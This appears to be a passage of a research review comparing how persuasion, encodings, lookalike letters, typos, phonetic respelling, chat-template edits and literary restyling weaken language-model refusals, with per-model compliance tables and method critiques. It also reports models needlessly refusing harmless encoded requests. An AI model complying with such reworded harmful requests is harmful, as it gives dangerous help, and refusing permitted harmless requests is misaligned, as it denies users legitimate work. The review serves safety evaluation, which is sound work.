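Latif and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They applied the 20 changes to 17 set-ups, which were nine models plus four sizes of Qwen3 tested with thinking mode both on and off. They used SORRY-Bench's judge, but their own software to decode the replies and translate them into English.

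This table gives compliance rates in per cent, not changes from the plain rate. The last column gives each model's rate under whichever of the 20 changes worked best on it.

| Model | Plain requests | Writing style | Persuasion | Encoding | Translation | Highest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 57.6 |
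| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 88.4 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 58.6 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 0.9 | 32.6 | 98.0 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 6.9 | 25.9 | 98.0 |

Persuasion defeated refusals most often for every model in the table except GPT-5.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, complied with 13.1% of plain requests and with 91.5% when the user misrepresented themselves or the situation. Its rate on plain requests was the lowest in the table, so testing only those would have made it look like the safest model.

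Persuasion roughly doubled compliance in the two Claude models, but GPT-5.5 complied no more often on average under persuasion than with plain requests. Slang produced GPT-5.5's highest compliance rate. Some of GPT-5.5's resistance may come from the system around the model. Of its 440 replies to plain requests, 54 were empty and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37, and Latif and colleagues counted all of these as safe. They also limited each GPT-5.5 reply to 1,024 tokens, so the model may have returned empty replies because it used all its tokens on hidden reasoning before answering.

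The rates for the commercial models are high partly because SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether a reply serves the request, and some of the requests are for things that many developers would allow, such as drafting a lease. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether answers to the plain requests were unsafe, the rates for the three commercial models fell from 17–23% to 3–6%. A stricter judge would probably lower the persuasion figures too. The table is therefore better evidence that persuasion works on the Claude models than of how often it gets dangerous help from them.

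A model's weakness to persuasion can also change with training. Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, extra safety training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. Its compliance with plain requests fell from 38.5% to 19.0%, and its highest compliance rate under any of the 20 changes fell from 58.8% to 23.4%. Afterward, compliance averaged 15.7% under persuasion, slightly below the 17.6% under changes in writing style. The study did not adequately test for over-refusal, so some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

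### Thinking on and off

In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has the same parameters with this mode on or off, so comparing the two shows the effect of thinking without any difference in training. The table gives compliance rates in per cent, again from SORRY-Bench's judge.

| Qwen3 size | Plain, thinking off | Plain, thinking on | Highest single change, off | Highest single change, on |
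|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.8 | 82.8 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| 1.7B | 50.6 | 72.8 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| 4B | 31.3 | 53.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| 8B | 37.1 | 58.6 | 92.6 | 98.0 |

Thinking raised compliance with plain requests by 14 to 22 percentage points. It raised the highest compliance rates, reached under the most effective changes, by only 3 to 5 points because they had little room to rise. Under the change that most often defeated its refusals, the 8B model refused or failed to answer 7.4% of requests without thinking and 2.0% with it, a drop of nearly three quarters. On plain requests, the drop was about a third.

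The effect looks smaller under the other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated only the final answers to about 1,600 plain requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. On requests that the model answered in both modes, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The rise for the 8B model was just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.0535).

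One reason for the gap may be that SORRY-Bench's judge read whole replies for at least some of these tests. These can include visible reasoning, where a model may work through harmful details before refusing. When Latif and colleagues had Haiku also count harmful content in the reasoning, the increases were larger, at 10.0, 13.4, 6.5 and 5.2 points.

These results are for one family of small open-weight models. They don't show that reasoning makes models less safe in general.

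### Tests with other designs

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a different order when they tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on five types of prompt, with 50 prompts of each type. Obfuscation, which in their study covers codes, altered spelling and other languages, had the highest rate of harmful replies, at 62.3%. Hypothetical framing followed at 53.4%, then role play at 14.0%, attempts to override the model's instructions at 8.0%, and direct requests at 7.7%.

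Those rates include partial answers with heavy caveats or missing detail. The judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, rated only 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated prompts fully harmful, but obfuscation still ranks first by this stricter count. It accounts for about 25 of the roughly 45 fully harmful replies in the study. The other 20 or so came from four families with 350 replies each, so none of those families could have had a rate above about 6%.

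A better reason to doubt the result is that Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. Each family also had its own prompts, so the obfuscated ones may have asked for less harmful things. Xie and colleagues put the same 440 requests through every change, which makes their ranking more convincing. The wide gap between hypothetical framing and role play is still a reason not to treat all fictional framings as equally effective.

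A test of recent Claude models supports the SORRY-Bench order. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. A single persuasive rewrite produced harmful compliance in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. Fixed transformations, including encodings, split-up requests and stock role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts on the same models, respectively.

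In Franco's tests, persuasion was about 18 times as effective as the fixed transformations on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as effective on Fable 5. Latif and colleagues also found persuasion more effective, but they measured a 48% success rate for it on Opus 4.8, compared with Franco's 3%. Franco used different requests and rewrites, and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed that the reply was harmful.

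Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, instead of using a fixed set of prompts. The students wrote mostly in Italian, and their nine tasks included drawing out biased or harmful content, making the model state falsehoods, and getting it to reveal a secret word. They produced 1,364 conversations with about three attacking messages each, and 185 of those conversations (13.6%) succeeded.

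Trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by automated search succeeded most often, in 23.5% of conversations. Among the techniques people could write themselves, success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for planting false or harmful material in the conversation for the model to build on. Role play and fiction succeeded in 15.1% of conversations, and persuasion in 14.4%. When students used no recognisable technique, the rate was 6.4%.

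Encoding again succeeded less often than persuasion, but there is too little data to draw a firm conclusion. Encoding or obfuscation succeeded in only 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), and the 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 15.3% includes the rates for persuasion and role play.

The students also chose their own techniques and often combined them. The category counts add up to 2,457, or nearly two labels per conversation, so one success can raise the rates of several families. The tasks differed in difficulty too. On one task, which involved breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, 48% of attempts succeeded. Any technique that students favoured for that task would look stronger than it was.

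Choosing combinations of techniques at random makes it easier to tell what each technique contributes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random combinations with and without each technique. Some techniques added nothing or reduced the attacks' success, and the effect of others depended on the model and the subject.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

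Even when every type of change is applied to the same requests, the changed versions can differ in content as well as form. GPT-4 may have softened some of SORRY-Bench's requests as it rewrote them, which would probably have made persuasion look weaker than it is. Xie and colleagues judged each reply against the original request, so a reply that served only a milder version should have counted as a refusal. They also noticed that persuasive requests sometimes produced a list that looked helpful but didn't resolve the request. If the judge mistook such lists for real help, the results would overstate persuasion's effect.

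Persuasion also adds content. "How do I bake bread at home?" might become "My father's doctor wants him to eat less salt, and shop bread is full of it. How do I bake bread at home?" The second version asks for the same thing but adds a purpose and a claim about the world. With a harmful request, an added purpose could change what a reasonable person would do if it were true. A rise in compliance may therefore be due to the claim, the tone, or just the extra length. One way to test the effect of length would be to add the same amount of text without giving any reason to comply.

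Xie and colleagues' average for persuasion also depends on their choice of techniques. It covers only five, while an earlier catalogue lists 40.

Xie and colleagues also put each encoded request into a template with worked examples that showed the model how to read the code and reply in it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a comparison of plain and encoded requests attributes the effect of such a template to the encoding. Testing a third version, with the template but without the encoding, separates the two effects. The difference between the plain version and the third version is the effect of the template, and the difference between the third version and the encoded version is the effect of the encoding.

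A model's worst result can differ greatly from its average. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 91.5% was the highest of 20 results, selected after the test, while its average over all 20 changes was 32.8%. The high figure wasn't a fluke, since the five persuasion techniques together averaged 82.8%. The 91.5% shows what a user could achieve with the most effective of the tested changes. Neither 91.5% nor 32.8% estimates how often the model would comply in ordinary use, which depends on how often people write in each of these ways.

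An average over all the changes can hide a serious weakness. Persuasion doubled Claude Opus 4.8's compliance, but the model's average over the 20 changes was 21.0%, compared with 23.2% for plain requests, so rewording seems to have made it slightly safer. The four encodings, which averaged 0.8%, pulled the figure down. The average over the other 16 changes is 26.0%, so rewording without encoding seems to have made the model less safe.

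## What happens when a request is encoded, misspelled or reformatted?

Encoding a harmful request or replacing its letters with symbols usually makes small models less likely to comply, because they can no longer read it. Larger models can read more encodings, so these changes can get past their refusals, but these models often understand an encoded request and still refuse it. Typos and stray characters have less predictable effects, and few studies have measured the effect of formatting alone.

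### Encoded and altered text in small models

The most detailed test is *Quad-State Safety Evaluation*, published in October 2026. Pavan Maddula, an independent researcher, had a language model write 300 harmful requests, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and harassment. A program then made six changed versions of each request, which brought the total to 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each answered every prompt once, giving 10,500 responses. Simple rules and a judge model sorted these into harmful compliance, safe responses, comprehension failures and indeterminate replies.

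The encoded version gave each request in Base64, with an instruction to decode it. Another version used leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, so that "bread" becomes "br34d". The lookalike version used Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, and the mixed version combined leetspeak, lookalike letters and emojis. The two lightest versions added emojis or invisible characters without changing the spelling.

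| Version (1,500 responses each) | Harmful compliance, % | Safe response, % | Comprehension failure, % | Harmful compliance without Mistral 7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.87 | 76.87 | 0.27 | 5.8 |
| Emojis | 20.27 | 79.60 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Invisible characters | 17.20 | 82.13 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Lookalike letters | 16.87 | 76.33 | 6.33 | 6.4 |
| Leetspeak | 2.40 | 60.40 | 36.47 | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 2.40 | 62.40 | 34.47 | 0.0 |
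| Base64 | 0.13 | 32.93 | 65.60 | 0.2 |

The last column follows from the published rates for each model. Indeterminate replies make up the rest of each row.

Base64 encoding cut harmful compliance from 343 responses to 2, but comprehension failures rose from 4 to 984. Models often replied that they had decoded the text, then gave an unrelated answer. Mistral 7B responded to three harmful requests with a tomato sauce recipe, instructions for a paper aeroplane and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. It also misread "573p-by-573p", leetspeak for "step-by-step", as an image size in pixels.

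Mistral 7B produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful responses (85%) and complied with 91% of plain requests, so the pooled figures mostly reflect one model that rarely refuses. The pooled rate fell 6 points under lookalike letters only because Mistral's rate dropped from 91% to 59%. In the other four models combined, harmful responses rose from 70 to 77 out of 1,200, which could be due to chance.

Emojis and invisible characters hardly affected comprehension, but harmful compliance in the two Gemma models fell from 12.0% and 7.3% to between 0.3% and 1.3%. Both versions also turned the request into a "How to" question, which may have mattered more than the emojis or invisible characters. Phrasing a request as a question had lowered compliance in six of the eight models in SORRY-Bench, and the version with lookalike characters, which wasn't phrased as a question, made no significant difference to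 the Gemma models.

A human check suggests that the judge missed some harmful responses. An annotator relabelled 29 responses from the Base64, leetspeak and mixed versions that the judge had labelled comprehension failures. The annotator agreed on 19 and considered six safe, two harmful and two indeterminate. If the same share of all 2,048 comprehension failures in those versions were harmful, the judge would have missed about 140 harmful responses, nearly twice the 74 it found. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but even with 140 more, the rate of harmful responses for those versions would be about 5%, far below the rate for plain requests.

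The results may not apply to large chatbots. Maddula ran compressed versions of five models, which may read unusual text less well, and told three of them to keep their replies under 75 words. He also tested a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but left it out of the main results because different settings in part of its run produced 490 empty replies, none of them to leetspeak requests. GPT-OSS misread only 4% of the leetspeak requests and complied with 1.7%, compared with 1.0% of those in plain English, so it could apparently read leetspeak and still refuse.

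### Refusals of harmless encoded text

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested lookalike letters with harmless requests as a control, which Maddula's test lacked. The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request once in plain text and once with lookalike letters, inside a template stating that an encoding was used. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

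| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Lookalike, harmful | Lookalike, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Once requests were written with lookalike letters, Llama refused harmless ones as often as harmful ones. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown this and would have rated the four models about equally safe. The models could decode 88% to 98% of text in this form, so failure to read it doesn't explain why Llama refused both equally often.

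The researchers also put unaltered requests into the same template. Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, up from 10% without it. Qwen refused 12%, about the same as without the template, and its rate rose to 33% only when the letters were changed too. The extra refusals therefore came mainly from the template in Llama and from the changed letters in Qwen.

Maddula's lookalike version had no such template. That may be why Mistral 7B complied with 59% of his lookalike requests but refused 91% of those in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, although the requests themselves also differed.

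The control also casts doubt on some of Maddula's safe responses. His study classed about 73% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to Base64 as safe, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) both found that this model couldn't decode Base64. Most of those replies were probably refusals of text the model couldn't decode. The same may explain Gemma 2 9B's 83%, unless that model could decode the requests.

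More training reduces these needless refusals but doesn't remove them. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from successive stages of post-training. Between the first and last versions, refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 16% in plain text and from 79% to 48% with lookalike letters. Refusals of harmful requests with lookalike letters went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance, so a test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement.

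### When a model can read the encoding

If models can read kinds of text that their safety training missed, as Wei and colleagues argued, there should be a capability threshold, since an encoded request can produce harmful help only if the model can read it:

harmful compliance = share of requests the model reads × share of those it complies with

If a model complies with 30% of the encoded requests it can read, its compliance rate across all encoded requests is 6% when it can read 20% of them and 27% when it can read 90%.

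*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also tested a second encoding, the bold letters that Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, provides for mathematics. Mistral couldn't read them and refused every request, harmful or not. The other three models read them perfectly, and their refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 92% to 59% in Llama, from 92% to 86% in Qwen and from 95% to 44% in Tülu. The replies that weren't refusals did not necessarily comply with the harmful requests. The researchers reported no compliance rates because the judge they tried had flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless requests in plain text as successful attacks.

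*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured separately how well four models read 50 harmful requests and how often they complied. The plain version of the requests included an added sentence that nudged the model to answer. ROT13, the second encoding in the table, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. All figures are percentages.

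| Model | Plain, complied | Base64, decoded | Base64, complied | ROT13, decoded | ROT13, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 100 | 10 | 98 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 78 | 44 | 0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 6 |

Compliance rose only where the model could decode the request. Gemini complied more often with requests in Base64, which it could mostly decode, and less often with those in ROT13, which it couldn't. Llama 3.1 8B could decode neither and complied far less often than with plain requests. GPT-4o could decode both, and it complied with five requests in Base64 and 12 in ROT13, up from zero in plain text. The Base64 increase falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the ROT13 increase is clearly significant.

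Models didn't always comply more often when they could read an encoding. Llama 3.1 70B decoded 78% of the Base64 requests and complied with them about as often as with plain English requests. It decoded none of the ROT13 requests yet complied with 28% of them. Handa and colleagues think models can infer a request from fragments. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini decoded ordinary sentences better than random letters, which suggests they partly guess from context. Alternatively, the judge may have marked some replies as unsafe even though they didn't answer the request.

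When Handa and colleagues applied two ciphers to the same request, one on top of the other, GPT-4o's highest compliance rate rose from 40% to 78%. The highest rates of the other three models, which could rarely decode two layers, fell. This is the clearest evidence that a more capable model can be at greater risk from encoding, but it comes from 50 requests and models that are now two years old.

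Among open-weight models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B could decode Base64. When tested on 150 encoded requests in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 21% and 18% of their replies, respectively, scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Maddula's smaller models complied with 0.13% of Base64 requests. The requests and scoring differed, but the gap is consistent with a capability threshold, below which models can't decode a request well enough to comply with it.

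There is less evidence on the most capable models. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models would follow instructions written in invisible characters, but not whether they would refuse harmful ones. With tools enabled and hints about the encoding, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in one scheme and almost none in another. Claude Opus followed 48% to 68% in the first scheme and 100% in the second. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, followed fewer than 3% across all conditions. The encodings a model can read therefore seem to depend on its maker as well as its general ability.

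*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) included 19 ciphers and measured how accurately models answered benchmark questions. Detailed decoding instructions helped more capable models, but less capable ones seemed unable to use them, which again concerns the ability to read encoded text.

Neither result shows that encoding has become more dangerous for current chatbots. Latif and colleagues found low compliance rates for encoded requests, but these don't settle the question either, because their judge recorded only whether a reply fulfilled the request. The low rates could come from refusals, safety filters or chatbots misreading the requests.

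Safety filters can also fail to read encoded requests. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) found that the open filters Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in each of eight encodings. If a chatbot can read an encoding that its filter can't, its safety depends on the model's own refusals.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reports high success for encodings in most of the open models it tested, and an average of 58.7% for lookalike letters from other alphabets. These results seem to contradict Maddula's, but a success rate of this size can still be lower than the rate for plain requests. In Maddula's test, for example, Mistral 7B's compliance fell from 91% to 59%. Showing whether lookalike letters helped would require the same models' rates on plain requests and a separate count of misreadings.

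### How a changed letter changes the tokens

A model can understand a misspelled request and still fail to refuse it. One proposed cause is tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens.

To build a common type of tokeniser, developers start with single characters and count which neighbours appear together most often in a large body of text. They merge the most frequent pair into a new token, count again, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose a much simplified tokeniser has learned four merges, in this order:

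1. o + r → or
2. w + or → wor
3. l + d → ld
4. wor + ld → world

The software applies the merges to new text in the same order. "World" starts as five letters and ends as one token. In "wrold", the o and r are swapped, so only the third merge applies, and the word ends as four tokens: w, r, o and ld. A Cyrillic "о" looks like a Latin one but has a different character code, so it also blocks the first merge. An invisible character between two letters has the same effect.

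The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. Training has adjusted the numbers for "world" over many sentences containing that word, but when the tokens are w, r, o and ld, the model has to infer the word from the pieces.

Models are good at reading text split into single letters when the letters are correct. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, gave models school maths problems with every letter as a separate token. Qwen3-30B solved 91.4%, compared with 94.1% under normal tokenisation, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3%, compared with 93.6%.

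Heavy misspelling did much more damage. Zhuo and colleagues put four typing errors into each word they altered, choosing only words longer than two letters. Qwen3-30B solved 48.2% of the problems when 30% of those words were altered and 1.1% when all of them were. Larger Qwen3 models were more robust than smaller ones, but size didn't predict the results across model families. With an invisible character after every visible one, Llama 3.1 70B solved 10.0% of the problems and the smaller Qwen3-30B solved 43.4%.

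Training may link refusals to the usual tokens for a dangerous word, so the pieces of a misspelled word could convey its meaning without triggering a refusal. Zhuo and colleagues' results support only part of this explanation, that models can understand unusual tokens. Repeating their experiment with harmful requests, keeping the letters the same but changing how they are split into tokens, would show whether the tokens alone weaken refusals.

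### Random edits, typos and phonetic spelling

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested random edits on 17 models, including versions of Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. A program changed, inserted or deleted characters at about 5% of the positions in each harmful request, or added a random string of equivalent length. They tested 25 random versions of each request for each type of edit. To limit false positives, they counted a success only if the share of compliant replies passed a threshold set using human labels.

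Editing characters raised the attack success rate by at least 10 percentage points in nearly all models, and in some it was about twice as effective as adding a string. Vega and colleagues suggest that edits inside words disturb the original tokens more than an added string does.

Much of the effect may come from the number of tries. In the main test, the researchers used temperature 0, so the plain request got only one try, while the edited versions got 25. At higher temperatures, where the plain request also got 25 tries, random edits tended to lower the success rate. Deleting characters still raised it in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, so edits can sometimes work better than repeating the plain request.

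Larger models were usually safer under random edits, but Phi 3 Medium was less safe than the smaller Phi 3 Mini. Compressing models to 4 bits per parameter, as Maddula did, often made them less safe. For Llama 3, it raised the success rate of random edits by an average of 10.5 points.

Training a model to resist such changes can also make it refuse harmless requests. Vega and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr trained to resist machine-optimised strings at the end of a request. It refused harmless questions more often when random characters followed them.

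*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) kept trying new random edits of each request until one got a harmful reply. The method worked on every leading model in the study. Because it made so many tries, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single typo.

Typos can also turn a harmful reply into a refusal. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models with typos and paraphrases in *Can Typos Cause Harm?* and found changes in both directions. These changes can cancel out in an overall compliance rate. If typos turn 10 of 100 replies from safe to harmful and another 10 from harmful to safe, the rate stays the same even though a fifth of the replies have changed.

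Phonetic spelling changes the letters of a word but keeps its sound, as in "dezain" for "design". In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested this technique with 460 harmful requests. They first turned each request into a hypothetical scenario in English, then replaced some words with Hindi in Latin letters, and finally respelled sensitive words by sound. The table shows the percentage of replies that their judge rated harmful at each step, averaged over six temperatures.

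| Model | English scenario | With Hindi words | With Hindi words and phonetic spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 24 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 34 | 63 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24 | 65 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 68 |

Phonetic spelling raised the rate by 26 points in GPT-4o-mini and 29 in Llama, but lowered it by 10 points in Gemma and 6 in Mistral. This may be because some models read the respelled requests better than others. Among replies that weren't refusals, 99% of GPT-4o-mini's and 95% of Llama's were relevant to the original question, compared with 65% of Gemma's and 74% of Mistral's.

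Aswal and Jaiswal measured what phonetic spelling adds to a hypothetical scenario that already contains Hindi words. They didn't test it in otherwise ordinary English, so the effect of the spelling alone could be smaller or larger. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 61% of the English requests but only 7% of the respelled ones, which used the whole combination.

To find the cause, Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal in Llama 3 8B. Sensitive words contributed strongly when spelled normally, but respelling split them into harmless-looking tokens that contributed much less. The analysis covered only requests on which phonetic spelling had worked well, so it can't show how common this pattern is. The published example also replaced one sensitive word with a Hindi phrase, so it changed the language as well as the spelling.

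Aswal and Jaiswal also trained a simple classifier on the activity in each of Llama's 32 layers to distinguish harmful from harmless English requests. On respelled requests, the classifiers were about 99% accurate in layers 7 to 17 but no better than chance in layers 24 to 32. They then trained the layers after the 17th to treat respelled requests like their English versions. This cut harmful compliance from 46% to 22% on a set of 521 automatically respelled requests, and the replies stayed relevant.

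The experiment is good evidence that the later layers handled the respelled requests differently and that this weakened refusals. It is weaker evidence about tokenisation, because the training also taught those layers to handle the Hindi words.

### Chat templates, punctuation and structured text

Safety training usually relies on the model's chat template, the fixed format with markers around each message. This may be why changing the format can weaken refusals, as *ChatBug* (2024) found. Anyone who knows the template can make such changes, and the templates of open-weight models are often public.

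Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the markers affected some models more than others. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared small models before and after distillation, which trains them on a larger model's outputs. Distillation made the models less safe both with and without the chat format, but the size of the change depended on the format.

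Adding a single character to the input can stop some models from refusing harmful requests. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) added a space at the end of the template, just before the model's reply. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of 14 open models and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. With the space added, the share counted as harmful rose from 3% to 100% in Vicuna 7B, from 21% to 58% in Mistral 7B and from 0% to 37% in Qwen2 72B. It stayed at 0% in Llama 2 and reached only 3% in Llama 3.

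Keyword matching is generally an unreliable way to classify replies, but when Lin and colleagues checked 80 by hand, they found that it had classified 74 correctly. The more important limitation is that someone typing into an ordinary chatbot can't make this change, because the software adds the template around their message. Making it requires direct control of an open-weight model, or an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. Using such interfaces, Lin and colleagues found that the most effective single character raised the rate from 0% to 33% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

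Lin and colleagues again use tokenisation to explain the effect of the space. Tokenisers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space rarely appears as a separate token. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time with five of the six tokenisers. A space at the end of the template may therefore lead a model to begin a numbered list, after which it is less likely to refuse. Vicuna and Mistral did usually begin their replies with a number after the added space.

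The tokeniser can't be the whole cause, because Llama 2 uses the same one as Vicuna and was unaffected. Training also matters. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary examples and another on the same examples with a space before each reply. In tests with the added space, the first copy gave harmful replies to 99% of requests and the second to 23%. Punctuation marks still drew harmful replies from the second copy, so the fix was specific to the character used in training.

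*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) has the best controlled figures on adding symbols to the request itself. A program scattered mathematical symbols through each request or arranged its parts like an equation, without changing the words. Across four models, harmful compliance averaged 11.0% with the notation and 8.0% without it, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The average for plain requests across eight models was 10.0%, which isn't directly comparable with the four-model average for notation.

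This small average combines opposite effects in different models. GPT-4o-mini complied with 12.6% of plain requests and with 17.6% to 30.2% of those with mathematical notation, depending on the type of notation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 10.7% to between 0% and 3.1%. When another language model rewrote the requests as full mathematical problems, compliance averaged 46.3% across all eight models. The rewriting changed the words and the task as well as the format, so this result doesn't show that mathematical notation itself weakens refusals.

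*CodeAttack* (2024) found that the more a request looked like ordinary code, the more likely it was to get past refusals in GPT and Claude models of the time. This fits the idea that safety training contains few examples of such text. But the method also gave the model code to complete, so the effect could come from that task rather than the layout.

There is little controlled evidence on simpler formatting changes, such as putting a request in a table, a bulleted list or JSON (a common data format) without changing its words. The results for symbols suggest that any effect could make some models refuse more often and others less often, so an average across models might show almost no change even if some were strongly affected.

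## Why do changes of style and persuasive framing work so often?

A restyled or persuasive request stays easy to understand, so a model that doesn't refuse it can usually answer it. Restyling can remove the alarming words and familiar phrases that models learned to refuse. Persuasion leaves the alarming words in place but adds a reason to help. Both raise compliance in many models, but some of the largest published figures are probably too high because the researchers didn't check whether the replies answered the original request.

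### Paraphrase, style and framing

Researchers often use "paraphrase" to mean plain rewording, a change of style or genre, or the addition of a reason or story, although the measured effects of these changes differ greatly. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning made little difference to compliance. In SORRY-Bench, changes of style raised compliance by an average of 5 points and persuasion by 38. Readers therefore learn little from a success rate for "paraphrase" unless they know which kind of change produced it.

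Grammar alone can also affect whether a model refuses. *Mood Matters* (2026) compared the same kinds of request in different grammatical forms. The model refused 100% of harmful requests written as commands and 98% of those written as statements, the two highest rates of any form. It also refused harmless requests most often in these forms, at 25% and 30%. A model that judged only content would have no reason to refuse harmless commands more often than harmless questions. But most models in SORRY-Bench did the opposite, complying less often with questions than with commands.

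### Literary and scholarly restyling

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest test of restyling. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate in five ways: as a science-fiction tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmented text, a theological dispute and a rambling memoir. Each rewrite also came with a task, such as interpreting the passage or translating it into plain terms.

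Across 31 models, compliance was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.75% for the benchmark overall. The paper's results section gives 55.14% for the rewrites alone. The theological disputes had the highest rate, at about 65%, and the memoirs the lowest, at 36.8%. Compliance varied even more between models than between methods.

| Model | Compliance with rewritten requests, % |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2 |
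| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 |

A low compliance rate on the original requests did not predict a low rate on the rewritten ones. Based on the published differences, Kimi K2.5 complied with about 2% of the original requests and the three Claude models with about 3%. Kimi complied with 74% of the rewritten requests and the Claude models with 17%.

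The benchmark can't show how much of this is due to style. Galisai and colleagues added the interpretation tasks so that the model's training to complete tasks would compete with its training to refuse. A rewritten request therefore differs from the original in its vocabulary, its genre and what it asks the model to do. Testing the original wording with only the task added, and the restyled passage with a direct question instead of the task, would help separate these effects.

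The judging is a bigger problem. Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, voted on each reply, and people reviewed the cases the vote didn't settle. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested, and one of them had written the requests. Their instructions contained the reply but not the request, so they couldn't check whether the reply provided what the original request asked for.

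The judges also had instructions to mark a reply unsafe when uncertain, and to count a reply as safe only if it refused, explicitly or implicitly, and gave no actionable information. If a model misses the hidden purpose and writes a harmless essay about the theological dispute, the essay fails this definition because it doesn't refuse anything. The judges' low rate on the original requests doesn't show how often this happened, because most replies to those requests were probably ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify.

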